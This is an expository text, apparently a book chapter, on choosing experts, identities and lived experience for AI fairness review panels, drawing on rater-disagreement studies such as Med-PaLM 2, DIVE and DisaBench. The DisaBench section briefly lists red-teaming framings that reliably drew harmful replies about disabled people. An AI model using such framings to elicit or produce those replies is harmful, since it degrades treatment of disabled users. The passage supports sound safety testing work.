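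There is a simple identity behind this, which goes by the name of the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Suppose $n$ people estimate a true value $\theta$. Person $i$ gives the estimate $x_i$, and the group's answer is the average, $\bar{x}$. Then:

$$(\bar{x} - \theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. This follows from writing each person's error as $(x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - \theta)$, squaring it, and averaging over the group. The cross terms cancel because differences from an average always add up to zero.

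Suppose the true severity of a fault is 6 on a ten-point scale, and two raters give it 3 and 8. Their squared errors are 9 and 4, which average 6.5. Each rating is 2.5 away from the group's answer of 5.5, so the diversity is 2.5² = 6.25. The group's squared error is therefore 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25. If the ratings were 3 and 4, the average individual squared error would still be 6.5, but the diversity would be only 0.25 and the group's squared error 6.25. The first pair does better because one rating is too low and the other too high.

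More disagreement does not always help. Ratings of 1 and 10 also average 5.5, so the group's error is still 0.25. The diversity has risen to 20.25, but the average individual error has risen by the same amount. A rater with more extreme scores improves the group's result only if the errors cancel better than before.

The identity also needs a true value. The number of qualified applicants that the hiring tool rejected has one, even if nobody knows it yet. But there may be no correct score for how demeaning a rejection email is, in which case $\theta$ and both kinds of error are undefined. The organisers can still calculate that ratings of 3 and 8 have a diversity of 6.25, but they have no reason to think that 5.5 is closer to the truth than either rating. They could make the identity apply again by defining the true value as the average rating that all rejected applicants would give, but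 that requires deciding whose opinions count.

### Doctors, equity experts and consumers rate Med-PaLM 2

*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Google's 2024 study of its medical model Med-PaLM 2, contains the largest comparison of different kinds of rater. The model is now old, so how the raters differed is more interesting than the model's error rates.

The study collected 17,099 ratings from 282 people: 11 physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 US consumers. The equity experts had backgrounds such as social work, epidemiology and public health. In the main task, raters read one answer and reported whether it contained bias, considering six types such as stereotypical language or failing to challenge a prejudiced question. In other tasks, the physicians and equity experts compared two answers to the same question, or answers to two questions that differed only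 in a detail such as the patient's race.

Physicians and equity experts differed a lot in how often they reported bias on some questions and hardly at all on others. On a mixed set of 240 ordinary and deliberately provocative questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and equity experts in 22.0%. Across the study's seven collections of provocative questions, the rates were 14.1% for physicians and 12.6% for equity experts, a difference small enough to be chance. Physicians reported more bias than equity experts in answers to ordinary health searches. Seeing only the mixed set could have misled an organiser into concluding that equity experts are more sensitive to bias in general.

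These differences are also hard to attribute to profession alone. Five of the nine equity experts also had medical training, so the groups overlapped. One physician rated 3,006 items and one equity expert rated 2,783, together supplying about a third of the study's ratings. The differences between physicians and equity experts could therefore partly reflect the views of a few people who rated many items.

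Only the mixed set was rated by all three groups, and most of its answers had at least three raters from each group. The table shows the share of individual ratings in which the rater reported bias, and the share of answers judged biased by majority vote.

| Rater group | Single ratings | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 2% |
| Health equity experts | 22% | 8% |
| Consumers | 43% | 21% |

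Consumers reported the most bias on either count. The researchers suggest that consumers may have had a broader range of perspectives, or may have erred on the side of caution when a question needed expertise they lacked. The study had no independent standard of truth for deciding between these explanations.

Consumers also differed among themselves, most of all by age. People aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, and people aged 65 or over in 22%. Black consumers reported it in 59% and White consumers in 37%, a difference that remained after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. Asian consumers reported it in 61%, but there were only 12 of them, too few to rule out chance. Women and men did not differ significantly. Two consumer panels with the same ethnic mix could therefore report very different amounts of bias if the members of one were much younger.

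### One vote in five

The aggregation rule also changed the results. Counting an answer as biased if any rater reported bias raised the rates and widened the gaps between groups, while a majority vote lowered the rates and narrowed the gaps. For example, if three raters each independently flag 22% of answers, about 53% of answers will get at least one flag, but only 12% will get two or more. If each rater flags 8%, the figures are about 22% and 2%.

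Independence is a reasonable approximation here, because members of the same profession seldom flagged the same answers. The agreement statistics imply that two physicians gave the same verdict on the mixed set about 87% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 86% because physicians rarely reported bias. Equity experts agreed about 70% of the time, against 66% by chance. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09 for the physicians and 0.12 for the equity experts.

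In some cases it is clear which raters were right. The researchers tested Med-PaLM 2 on nine questions about racial myths in medicine, and five physicians and five equity experts rated the answers. Only one physician and one equity expert reported bias in an answer that repeated the false claim that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness. Most raters also did not flag answers recommending outdated kidney calculators that adjust for race. A majority vote in either group would have passed all of these answers.

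The coverage table suggests that one reason for the misses was a lack of dermatology expertise. The physicians' listed specialties were family medicine, general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine, and the equity experts' listed fields did not include dermatology either, so perhaps none of the ten people who read the question about skin was a dermatologist. Haste may also have contributed, since both expert groups spent a median of only about a minute on each item. Organisers can reduce both problems without enlarging the panel by sending factual claims to someone who knows the subject and investigating every flag before any vote.

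### Three psychiatrists, three standards

If a table lists candidates only by profession, three psychiatrists look interchangeable, with a Jaccard index of 1 for every pair. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how similar three psychiatrists are. After a 90-minute session in which they practised together and discussed their differences, the psychiatrists scored 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. They used eight five-point scales, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

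Their agreement was still poor. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, below the usual cut-off of 0.40 for even fair agreement. They disagreed most on replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least on replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

The lowest figure, 0.087, was for boundaries, meaning how well a reply made clear the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 replies that a colleague scored 4. Interviews showed that the two used different criteria. The stricter psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging 4 and 2 gives 3, a score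 that represents neither view. The error identity does not apply here because there is no agreed true value for the average to approach.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion could resolve such differences, since one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. They may be too pessimistic about this scale. The organisers could ask separately whether the AI identifies itself as an AI in its reply and whether it refers the user to a professional. All three psychiatrists would probably agree on these facts, leaving a much narrower disagreement about whether the reminder is necessary.

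The study had only three raters, and the researchers chose them for their different specialisms, theoretical approaches and patients, so it cannot show how much psychiatrists disagree in general. But it does show that psychiatrists can judge the same material differently even after training together. Listing a panel member only as "psychiatrist" in a coverage table is therefore too coarse if the review depends on what counts as a good reply. Organisers could add a column for each candidate's approach, or ask candidates to score the same few sample outputs before selecting the panel.

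### When a second reader is worth a seat

Choosing experts only for coverage produces a panel whose members cannot check one another. In the hiring example, the lawyer, the psychologist and the user researcher cover all eight questions, but only one of them is qualified to assess each question. If the lawyer misjudges whether a rule is lawful, the other two are unlikely to notice. If the psychologist has an unusual view of what makes an interview fair, the panel may present it as the profession's view.

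On a three-seat panel, giving some questions a second reader leaves others with none. The lawyer, the compliance officer and the psychologist would provide second readers for questions 1, 2 and 4 but leave questions 7 and 8 uncovered. To compare panels, the organisers can give one point for a question's first reader and a smaller amount, $w$, for its second. The panel with full coverage scores 8, and the panel with second readers scores $6 + 3w$. The second panel is better only if $w$ is more than two-thirds, which will seldom be true when the first reader is competent and the uncovered questions matter.

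The compliance officer overlapped too much for the third seat but is the best choice for a fourth. They would give three questions a second reader, while the employment adviser would do so for only two. Even with all five candidates on the panel, questions 5, 6 and 8 would each have only one reader. If those questions are important, the organisers need to look for more candidates.

The value of a second reader also depends on the question. On a factual matter, such as skin thickness, a second generalist may miss the same thing as the first, so a specialist would usually be a better choice. On a matter of judgement, a second psychiatrist can show that the profession is divided, though not that the first one is wrong, so it makes sense to choose someone with a different approach.

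An expert who gives a second opinion does not always need a seat on the panel. An outside lawyer, for example, could review the panel's two legal findings in an afternoon, leaving the seats for people with expertise the panel lacks.

A panel with little overlap also depends on its members knowing who knows what. *Making better decisions in groups* describes how co-workers learn one another's areas of expertise and then pass information to whoever has the relevant knowledge. Members of a new panel have not had time to learn this, so the organisers could give them the coverage table at the first meeting. The user researcher would then know to take a puzzling drop in interview scores to the psychologist, and the others would know that nobody else on the panel has the expertise to justify outvoting the user researcher when she reports a fault on old phones.

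## Deciding which social identities to recruit for

A coverage table records what candidates know, but organisers may also want members with particular social identities, such as a Black member or a member over 60. They have to choose which identities to recruit for because they cannot recruit for every combination. The thirteen characteristics that Bennett and colleagues listed would give 8,192 combinations even if each had only two values.

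One reason to recruit by identity is that people from different groups may notice different problems. Researchers have tested this by asking people from many groups to rate the same material. They have found real differences, but these are mostly small and depend on the material.

### Thirty groups rate 1,000 images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), a set of ratings that provides an unusually detailed test. They recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. After removing careless raters, they had 637 left.

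Each rater saw about 50 of 1,000 images that AI models had generated from short text prompts. Of these images, 450 raised a question of bias, 300 were sexual and 250 were violent. Raters scored each image from 0 to 4 twice, first for how harmful they found it and then for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

The table shows the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another. A value of 0.50 means no difference. The comparisons adjust for the raters' other characteristics and the topic of the image.

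| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black rater scores higher than White rater | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Woman scores higher than man | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Rater aged 18–27 scores higher than rater aged 44 or over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

In random pairs of one Black and one White rater, with ties split evenly, the Black rater would give the higher score for personal harm 57 times out of 100. Ethnicity therefore helps little in predicting a single rating. Age made almost no difference, although it was the largest divide among the consumers who rated Med-PaLM 2's medical answers. No ranking of identities holds for every system, so a small trial with the system's own outputs is worth running.

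The wording of the question also matters. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same ratings and reports that White raters averaged 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others. The second figure is close to the 1.09 that Black raters averaged for harm to themselves. Asking members to think about others may therefore recover part of the difference between the groups at no cost. But similar averages do not prove that the White raters identified the right images as harmful.

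### Agreement inside and outside a group

Rastogi and colleagues also asked whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. They used the group association index, which divides agreement within the group by agreement between the group and everyone else:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement with everyone else}}$$

Both parts correct for chance. An index above 1 means that members are more like one another than like outsiders.

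| Black raters, by age | Within the group | With everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–27 | 0.326 | 0.235 | 1.38 |
| 28–43 | 0.307 | 0.237 | 1.29 |
| 44 or over | 0.241 | 0.226 | 1.06 |

Race or age alone showed little of this pattern. The index was 1.12 for all Black raters and 1.04 for everyone aged 18 to 27, so neither figure would have led an organiser to expect 1.38 for young Black raters. Among all combinations of identities, only the values for the two younger Black groups remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. No combination of gender and age had a significant value. The published index values combine only two characteristics at a time, so they do not show whether young Black women differ from young Black men.

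Even among young Black raters, agreement was only 0.326. One young Black member could not reliably say how the others would judge an image.

The index can also mislead a recruiter. Older Black raters had an unremarkable index of 1.06, but their agreement with everyone else was the lowest of the 15 combinations of age and ethnicity. On a separate measure of correlation, Black men aged 44 or over were the least similar to the other groups. The index for older Black raters is low because they also disagreed with one another. If those disagreements reflect real differences of opinion, there is a strong case for including this group on the panel, because other members are unlikely to supply its views, but one person would represent it poorly. Careless rating would produce the same figures, so an organiser would need to read the raters' explanations before deciding.

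### What raters from one group would flag

Developers often collect three to five ratings of an image and average them. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this practice by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. They then counted the images that the group would usually flag and the others would usually pass.

Of the 450 bias images, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the others passed. White raters passed 17 that non-White raters flagged. In each of the three categories, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed, and they also flagged most of the images that men did. These numbers are more persuasive than the 0.57 because a company that recruited raters from only one group would have made different decisions about real images.

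However, a group can flag more images by being stricter about all of them. South Asian, Black and Latino raters also gave the three highest average scores for harm to others. If strictness explains the result, a company could catch many of the same images by lowering its threshold for flagging. Researchers could test this by adjusting the scores so that every group has the same average, then running the simulation again.

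The 637 raters also flagged many bias images that professional raters trained in safety policy had passed. This comparison is probably unfair to the professionals, because Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that had divided opinion. In 366 of the 1,000 cases, the person who submitted the image called it unsafe and all five professionals disagreed. The study did not record the professionals' identities, so their training, their backgrounds or both could explain why they passed these images. Favouring divisive images may also have enlarged the differences between ethnic groups, since ordinary outputs include many images that nobody finds harmful.

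### Sensitivity to harm against one's own group

A common reason for recruiting by identity is that people are better at recognising harm to their own group. In *STAR* (2024), a method for red teaming language models, the organisers try to send conversations that may harm a particular group to annotators from that group, on the grounds that lived experience makes them the best judges.

Wang and colleagues tested whether this kind of sensitivity explained the differences in DIVE. They measured how much higher each person scored harm to others than harm to themselves. This gap was 0.155 points smaller for women than for men. Removing the 350 sexual and gender-related images only reduced that difference to 0.140, which suggests that women were not reacting mainly to pictures of women. Removing 200 images about race and nationality also barely changed the difference between White and non-White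 raters, which went from 0.071 to 0.074.

The women and non-White raters seem to have judged harm differently in general, not just when the images showed people like them. The test was fairly coarse, though, because it combined all non-White raters, and averaging could have hidden a reaction confined to, say, South Asian raters.

Research on hate speech also gives only limited support to the idea. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 people. They found a mild tendency to rate hate against one's own group more severely, and not every group showed it.

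Outsiders sometimes see more harm in a post than members of the group it describes. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, with three raters from the group and three from outside it for each post. The two sets disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders tended to overestimate the harm in posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and to underestimate it in posts about Asian people. Identity cannot explain all of the disagreement, because agreement among raters was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30 to 0.47), and at that level two sets of three raters from the same group would also often disagree.

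Suvarna and colleagues treat the group's own ratings as correct, although the ratings alone cannot show that they are more accurate. On a panel, members of an affected group can prevent false alarms as well as find missed harms. Organisers should not limit a Black member to commenting on race, since the differences in DIVE extended to other subjects.

### Which traits matter for which harms

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). They also recorded each person's background, values and personality. These traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27%.

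Ethnicity did not predict how harmful people found the requests overall, but it slightly changed how they responded to particular harms. White raters gave more weight than others to crime, self-harm and harm to children, and less to sexual content. Ethnicity had no significant effect on the weight people gave to discrimination, but straight raters gave it less weight than others. All these effects were tiny, and the sample was too small to separate the non-White groups.

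An organiser who looked only at overall averages would have concluded that ethnicity was irrelevant. It is better to ask which identities matter for the specific harms under review. Sexual orientation, for example, may deserve more attention for a system that gives relationship advice than for one that reads X-rays.

Recruiters seldom ask about some of the traits that predicted overall ratings. Ratings were higher among people who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more often, and lower among men, liberals and people with more education. Experience of online abuse, which is not an identity, was one of the two strongest predictors of higher ratings.

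### Language models in place of raters

If a language model could predict how each group would rate an image, organisers might not need to recruit so many people. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small model from Google's Gemma family. They told it to judge images as someone of a given age, gender and ethnicity, then compared its scores with those of the matching raters. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means both sets of scores put the images in the same order and 0 means there is no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.23, compared with 0.02 when the instructions didn't include an identity.

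The improvement could have come from explaining the scale rather than from information the model had about the groups. In the published instructions, only the version with an identity said that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. A better test would include this explanation in every version, then compare how accurately the model predicts Black raters' scores when told to answer as a Black person and when told to answer as a White person.

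Giorgi and colleagues also gave language models invented identities and found that the models' biases differed significantly from those of the people they were supposed to imitate. Both studies used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so current models may do better.

GPT-5 predicted a person's ratings more accurately when Li and colleagues showed it a sample of that person's other ratings than when they showed it the average ratings of all participants. Its average error was 19.5 points out of 100 with the individual sample and 25.6 with the group averages. Such predictions could help organisers decide which outputs a panel should discuss. Real people would still need to supply the first ratings, and predicting what people would object to does not give them a say.

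### Political outlook

Political outlook can affect which groups people think of as disadvantaged, though organisers seldom list it beside ethnicity and gender. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,193 people in the United States about software that helps choose job candidates or decide who gets bail. Some participants read that the software treated every group alike, while others read that it favoured either historically marginalised or historically privileged groups. The descriptions did not name these groups.

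People of all political views approved of equal treatment and disapproved of favouring the privileged. They disagreed about favouring the marginalised. In hiring, liberals liked this about as much as equal treatment, while conservatives considered it as unfair as favouring the privileged. In the bail study, opinions split more clearly between White and non-White participants than between liberals and conservatives. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions had been systematically unjust did not change their opinions of the software.

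Lima and colleagues then asked participants which groups came to mind as historically marginalised. Overall, 82% named racial minorities, 23% named women or men, 16% named people on low incomes and 13% named LGBTQ+ people. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to mention race, gender and LGBTQ+ people in both studies, and men were less likely than others to mention gender. Participants answered unprompted, so someone who did not mention disabled people might still have agreed that they were marginalised.

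Whether to recruit for political outlook depends on the panel's job. It has little obvious relevance to explaining why a model reacts to overexposed X-rays. But it matters if the panel on the hiring tool must decide whether to raise the scores of applicants from disadvantaged groups. Liberals might easily approve this and conservatives might reject it, so a panel drawn from only one group could mistake its view for a general standard of fairness. Organisers of such a panel should include people with different outlooks or at least acknowledge that they have not. Political outlook also matters when the system deals with politics, such as a tool that summarises election news.

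In other cases, organisers can get much of the benefit without using a panel seat. They could ask a few people with different political views to read the draft list of affected groups and say what is missing or hard to justify. This helps because the organisers' own politics may have influenced the list before they recruited anyone.

### The evidence from ordinary teams

Research on team performance is one reason to expect little from recruiting by identity. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, that combined 2,638 results from 615 reports and covered three kinds of diversity.

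| Kind of diversity | Examples | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age, ethnicity | 0.014 |
| Cognitive | Education, values, personality | 0.020 |
| Job-related | Occupation, length of service | 0.042 |

All three correlations were well below 0.1, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. A correlation of 0.014 means roughly that a team with above-average demographic diversity has a 50.7% chance of above-average performance. Even this may be an overestimate, because studies with significant negative results for demographic diversity seemed less likely to be published. The correlations are also averages, and Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of true correlations for demographic diversity lie between −0.18 and 0.21, so diversity seems to help some teams and hinder others.

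Supporters of diverse panels can reply that running a company is a different task from finding bias. The make-up of the evidence partly supports them, since top management teams supplied 43% of the data and only 9% of the results on demographic diversity concerned race or ethnicity. A fairness panel also examines how a system treats different groups, so a member's identity may be directly relevant to the work, which is seldom the case when a board sets a sales target.

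The reply also works better for raters than for panels that hold discussions. According to Wallrich and colleagues, diversity gives a team more ideas to draw on but can also cause conflict and make communication harder. People who rate images on their own avoid these problems. DIVE offers some direct evidence for the benefit, since changing the raters' identities changed which images they flagged, although nobody could check whether the extra flags were correct.

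The reply is mostly untested for discussion panels. In the meta-analysis, job-related and cognitive diversity had stronger effects on difficult or creative tasks, which fairness review resembles, but demographic diversity did not. Wallrich and colleagues could not test whether feeling safe to speak makes a difference, because too few studies reported it. On the current evidence, organisers should not promise that a demographically varied panel will perform better. They can justify a seat more convincingly by explaining how the system might treat a particular group differently.

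### Choosing identities for the hiring tool

Organisers could start by going through the invented hiring tool's functions and asking whom each one might disadvantage. For career gaps, they would consider carers and people who have been ill. For speech scoring, they would consider people who stammer or speak a second language, as well as Deaf applicants. This produces a more relevant list than a standard form with boxes for ethnicity, gender and age.

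The next source of candidates is past failures, including those of similar systems. ChatGPT's treatment of women's ages in the résumé study, for example, is a reason to look closely at how the tool treats older women. Organisers should also consider failures outside computing. *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* (Vethman, Smit and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly targeted 26,000 families for fraud, with people of dual nationality among the worst affected. It also notes that the Dutch welfare system had historically disregarded Black single mothers of Surinamese descent. An organiser who knew this history could have identified a group to consult before anyone built the software.

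History also helps organisers choose intersections. Vethman and colleagues cite Kong's objection that picking subgroups from a list of attributes is arbitrary, because it directs attention to race and gender as categories instead of to racism and sexism. This is a fair criticism of trying to fill every combination in a table. Organisers can avoid the problem by asking what would happen to people with a particular combination of identities that would not happen to people with only one of them. A woman of 55 returning to work after caring for a parent might lose points for both the gap and her age. A younger woman and an older man could each miss how the two penalties add up, which is a good reason to recruit an older woman.

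The final step is to write down the reason for each proposed seat and remove those without one.

| Proposed seat | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Woman over 50 | Career gaps and age may count against her together | Recruit |
| Deaf person | The tool scores speech | Recruit |
| Person with English as a second language | The tool may mistake an accent for poor communication | Recruit |
| Black person | Audits of other hiring models have found racial gaps, and the tool analyses faces and voices | Recruit, and test the tool with matched CVs |
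| People with different political outlooks | They may disagree about correcting scores in favour of a group | Recruit only if the panel will decide on corrections |
| Member of a religious minority | The tool might react to names, clothing or voluntary work | Ask the engineers what data it uses, then decide |
| Another man under 40 | He would balance the numbers of men and women | No seat |

One person can fill several rows, such as a Deaf woman over 50, which leaves more room for others. But the table does not show whether she has had a career gap or used the tool. The panel's organizers also need to check what the law allows them to ask candidates and use in selection. If a row that was included for good reason stays empty, they should record this so that nobody mistakes the panel's lack of comments about that group for a finding that the tool treats it fairly.

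## Deciding which lived experience to recruit for

If the hiring panel needs someone who has had a career gap or spoken to the tool's camera, the organisers have to ask for that experience specifically. They also need a realistic idea of what such a person will add. There is little evidence on what to expect, and the most detailed comes from Microsoft's work with disabled annotators and a small experiment in which patients helped doctors plan a medical guideline.

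### What first-hand experience adds

People learn some things only because they have to deal with them. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, describe a disabled woman who knows which buildings in her city are accessible because she uses a scooter. An architect could find this out by checking every doorway but has little reason to. A Deaf neighbour who walks everywhere is also disabled but probably wouldn't know either.

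People can also discover a pattern by comparing their experiences. Stinson and Vlaad (2024), in *A feeling for the algorithm*, describe the body scanners at US airports. Before a traveller steps inside, an officer presses a pink or a blue button, and the software compares the traveller's body with a female or a male model. Many trans travellers trigger an alert whichever button the officer presses, and the alert usually leads to a pat-down. Trans people noticed the pattern by telling one another about their trips, but they also had to learn about the buttons from people who worked in airport security. A trans person who had never flown would have had nothing to report, and one who had flown only once might have thought the alert was bad luck.

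First-hand experience may also help people recognise a harmful answer that looks helpful. In one DisaBench prompt, a user who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. A thorough list answers the question but may worsen the user's anxiety. Someone who has had agoraphobia would probably see the problem immediately, though a psychiatrist might too.

Experience of a system is less useful for working out how common a problem is or what causes it. A forklift driver rejected by a hiring tool, for instance, can't tell how many other people it has rejected.

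### Turning an experience into a criterion

Suppose a council wants to review software that selects benefit claims for fraud checks. "Has used this benefit system in the past two years" is a better criterion for a panel member than "is poor" because it specifies the system, the person's contact with it and a time limit. "Is poor" would admit a student on a low income who has never claimed anything, and exclude someone who claimed for a year after losing a well-paid job and has since found another.

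The criterion may still be too broad. Most people who used the system may have received their money without trouble, so a panel reviewing wrongly stopped payments needs someone whose payments stopped. The time limit should depend on how often the system changes. Two years may be reasonable for a benefit system but too long for a hiring tool that its developers rebuilt last spring.

The same approach works for the hiring tool:

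| Vague criterion | Better criterion | Who might meet only the vague one |
|---|---|---|
| Is disabled | Has asked for an adjustment to a recorded video interview | A wheelchair user who has only had interviews in person |
| Is a carer | Has applied for jobs after at least a year away from work to care for someone | A parent who never left paid work |
| Is unemployed | Has received a rejection from this tool in the past year | Someone who looks for work only through friends |
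| Speaks English as a second language | Has recorded answers for this tool in a second language | A translator who has only sent written applications |

Organisers can also choose the wrong experience if they misunderstand the cause of a harm. Stinson and Vlaad give the example of street violence against trans women in the United States, which people often attribute to both sexism and transphobia. Some writers argue that hostility to sex workers is the more relevant factor. If they are right, a trans woman who has never done sex work would lack the experience that matters most. When the cause is uncertain, writing a recruitment criterion for each plausible explanation is safer.

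### DisaBench and its four annotators

Kim and colleagues used lived experience at two stages of DisaBench, first to decide what counts as harm and then to judge the models' replies.

The project began with five one-hour online workshops, attended by more than 100 disabled people. They and the red-teaming specialists described language model failures they had experienced or seen in tests. Participants also identified ways of asking questions that reliably produced harmful replies, such as writing as an employer or policymaker instead of a disabled person, or suggesting that people exaggerate conditions like chronic fatigue.

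Five working sessions then turned these failures into twelve categories of harm. Each category had to describe something models really did, and the disabled contributors could veto any category they did not recognise as meaningful, however easy it was to measure.

The team wrote 175 prompts, of which 81 were ordinary questions and 94 were attempts to provoke a harmful reply. They put each prompt to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, and collected 525 replies. Two annotators from a group of four judged each reply. Between them, the four had lived experience of mobility impairments, neurodiversity, mental health conditions and low vision.

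The two annotators disagreed on 143 replies, or 27.2%. Kappa averaged 0.31 but varied widely between categories. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Kappa was 0.18 for erasure and only 0.09 for pity, barely better than chance, though the pity figure is imprecise because it comes from only 33 replies. Kim and colleagues argue that the instructions did not cause the disagreement, since the same instructions produced good agreement on other categories. This is only partly convincing, because instructions that are clear about physical harm can still be vague about pity.

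Kim and colleagues report that, when rating the prompts for harm, each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories that matched their own disability. They also report that the annotators ranked the categories in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. These results are hard to reconcile, because people who rank twelve categories almost identically must nearly agree on which ones rank highest. Outsiders can't check the individual ratings, which the team is keeping private to protect the annotators. The reported match between ratings and disabilities is therefore a weak finding.

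The disagreements over replies are better evidence that one disabled member cannot represent all disabled people. If Microsoft had hired only one of these annotators, a colleague with a different disability would have disagreed with more than a quarter of that person's judgments. Even the team of four had no direct experience of being Deaf or hard of hearing, and relied on the workshops and published research. The final labels marked 30% of replies about hearing and speech as harmful, but no Deaf annotator had judged those replies.

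DisaBench also had no comparison group without lived experience of disability. The nearest thing was a fifth rater, a red-teaming specialist with no such experience, who settled the 143 disputes and judged 57 of those replies (40%) harmful. The annotators' own rate on these replies was 50%, because in every dispute exactly one of the two had seen harm. Kim and colleagues say that the fifth rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the category. That may be true, but one person's verdicts on the most contested replies are weak evidence about non-disabled people in general. The arrangement was also an odd choice for a project built on lived experience, since a person without a disability cast the deciding vote on 57 of the 124 replies that ended up labeled harmful.

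Two automatic filters caught only 1% and 2% of the harmful replies. This shows that software built to detect hate speech and other prohibited content misses pity and bad advice, but a careful non-disabled reader might still notice them. Researchers could test this by giving the same replies and instructions to a group of non-disabled people, ideally including some with relevant training, such as occupational therapists.

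### Doctors plan a guideline with and without patients

Armstrong, Mullins and colleagues (2018) used a comparison group in *Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development*. They studied the first step in writing a guideline, deciding what questions it should answer. The guideline covered the use of brain scans to detect amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. This step resembles the early part of a fairness review, when a panel decides what to investigate.

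The physicians trained together and then drew sealed envelopes that assigned them to one of two groups of eight. One group contained four physicians and four patient representatives: a person with mild cognitive impairment, that person's spouse, the spouse of someone with dementia, and an advocate from the Alzheimer's Association. The other group had guideline committee members who did not specialise in dementia in place of the patient representatives.

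The groups produced mostly similar questions. Both wanted to know how accurately the scan could diagnose Alzheimer's dementia, and both worried about wrong diagnoses, discrimination and job loss. Only the group with patients asked whether people would develop cognitive impairment within 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 years of the scan, and how fast they would decline. These outcomes fit what the patient had told the group about needing to plan for the future, although physicians in the group also helped choose the time points.

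The physicians-only group raised ideas that the patients' group did not. It asked how common positive scans were in the general population, and it suggested a tool to help patients and doctors make decisions together.

The group with patients met for 4 hours 11 minutes, and the physicians-only group for 2 hours 55 minutes. Part of the difference may be because the physicians-only group forgot to write plain-language versions of its questions. In the group with patients, the four physicians spoke 81% of the words. The four patient representatives spoke 14%, although they made up half the group. The non-specialist committee members in the physicians-only group also spoke 14%, which suggests that the patient representatives spoke little because they lacked specialist knowledge, not because they were patients.

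The main limitation is that the study had only one group of each kind. Random assignment prevented the organisers from giving the patients the most sympathetic physicians, but it could not rule out chance differences between two small groups. Two physicians-only groups would have written somewhat different lists, and nobody knows how different. The researchers would have needed several groups of each kind to measure the patients' effect reliably. They also knew which group they were analysing when they compared the discussions.

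The experiment also ended before anyone could tell whether the extra outcomes improved the guideline. Its results suggest organisers should expect patients to add a few important questions but not to transform the list. Those questions can still justify including patients, since the speed of decline, for example, matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to sell a house.

### Standpoint theory

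In philosophy, standpoint theory holds that people's social position affects what they can easily know, and that marginalised people have an advantage in understanding some parts of society. It developed from Marx's idea that workers are better placed than factory owners to see how owners exploit them. Feminist scholars later applied the idea to women.

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argues that research should start from marginalised people's lives because those lives raise questions that others seldom ask. In an example she takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women do much of the cleaning, cooking and care that frees men in powerful positions to concentrate on abstract work. The men tend to see this division of labour as natural, so they do not ask why women do this work or how it affects the economy, questions that become obvious when research starts from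 women's lives.

Harding does not claim that marginalised people already have the answers, which may depend on what policymakers and other powerful people do. Similarly, the forklift driver can ask why he was rejected so quickly, but someone else may have to look up the answer.

*Learning from the Outsider Within* (Collins, 1986) describes people who see a powerful group from close up without belonging to it. Its main example is Black women who worked as servants for white families in the United States. They knew the families intimately, and many concluded that their employers owed their status to racism rather than superior talent. Employers sometimes behaved as though the servants weren't there. The sociologist Judith Rollins, who worked as a domestic servant for her research, once sat in a kitchen writing notes for ten minutes while her employers talked without seeming to notice her. A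 temporary assistant in a recruitment office might similarly see how managers really use the hiring tool's scores.

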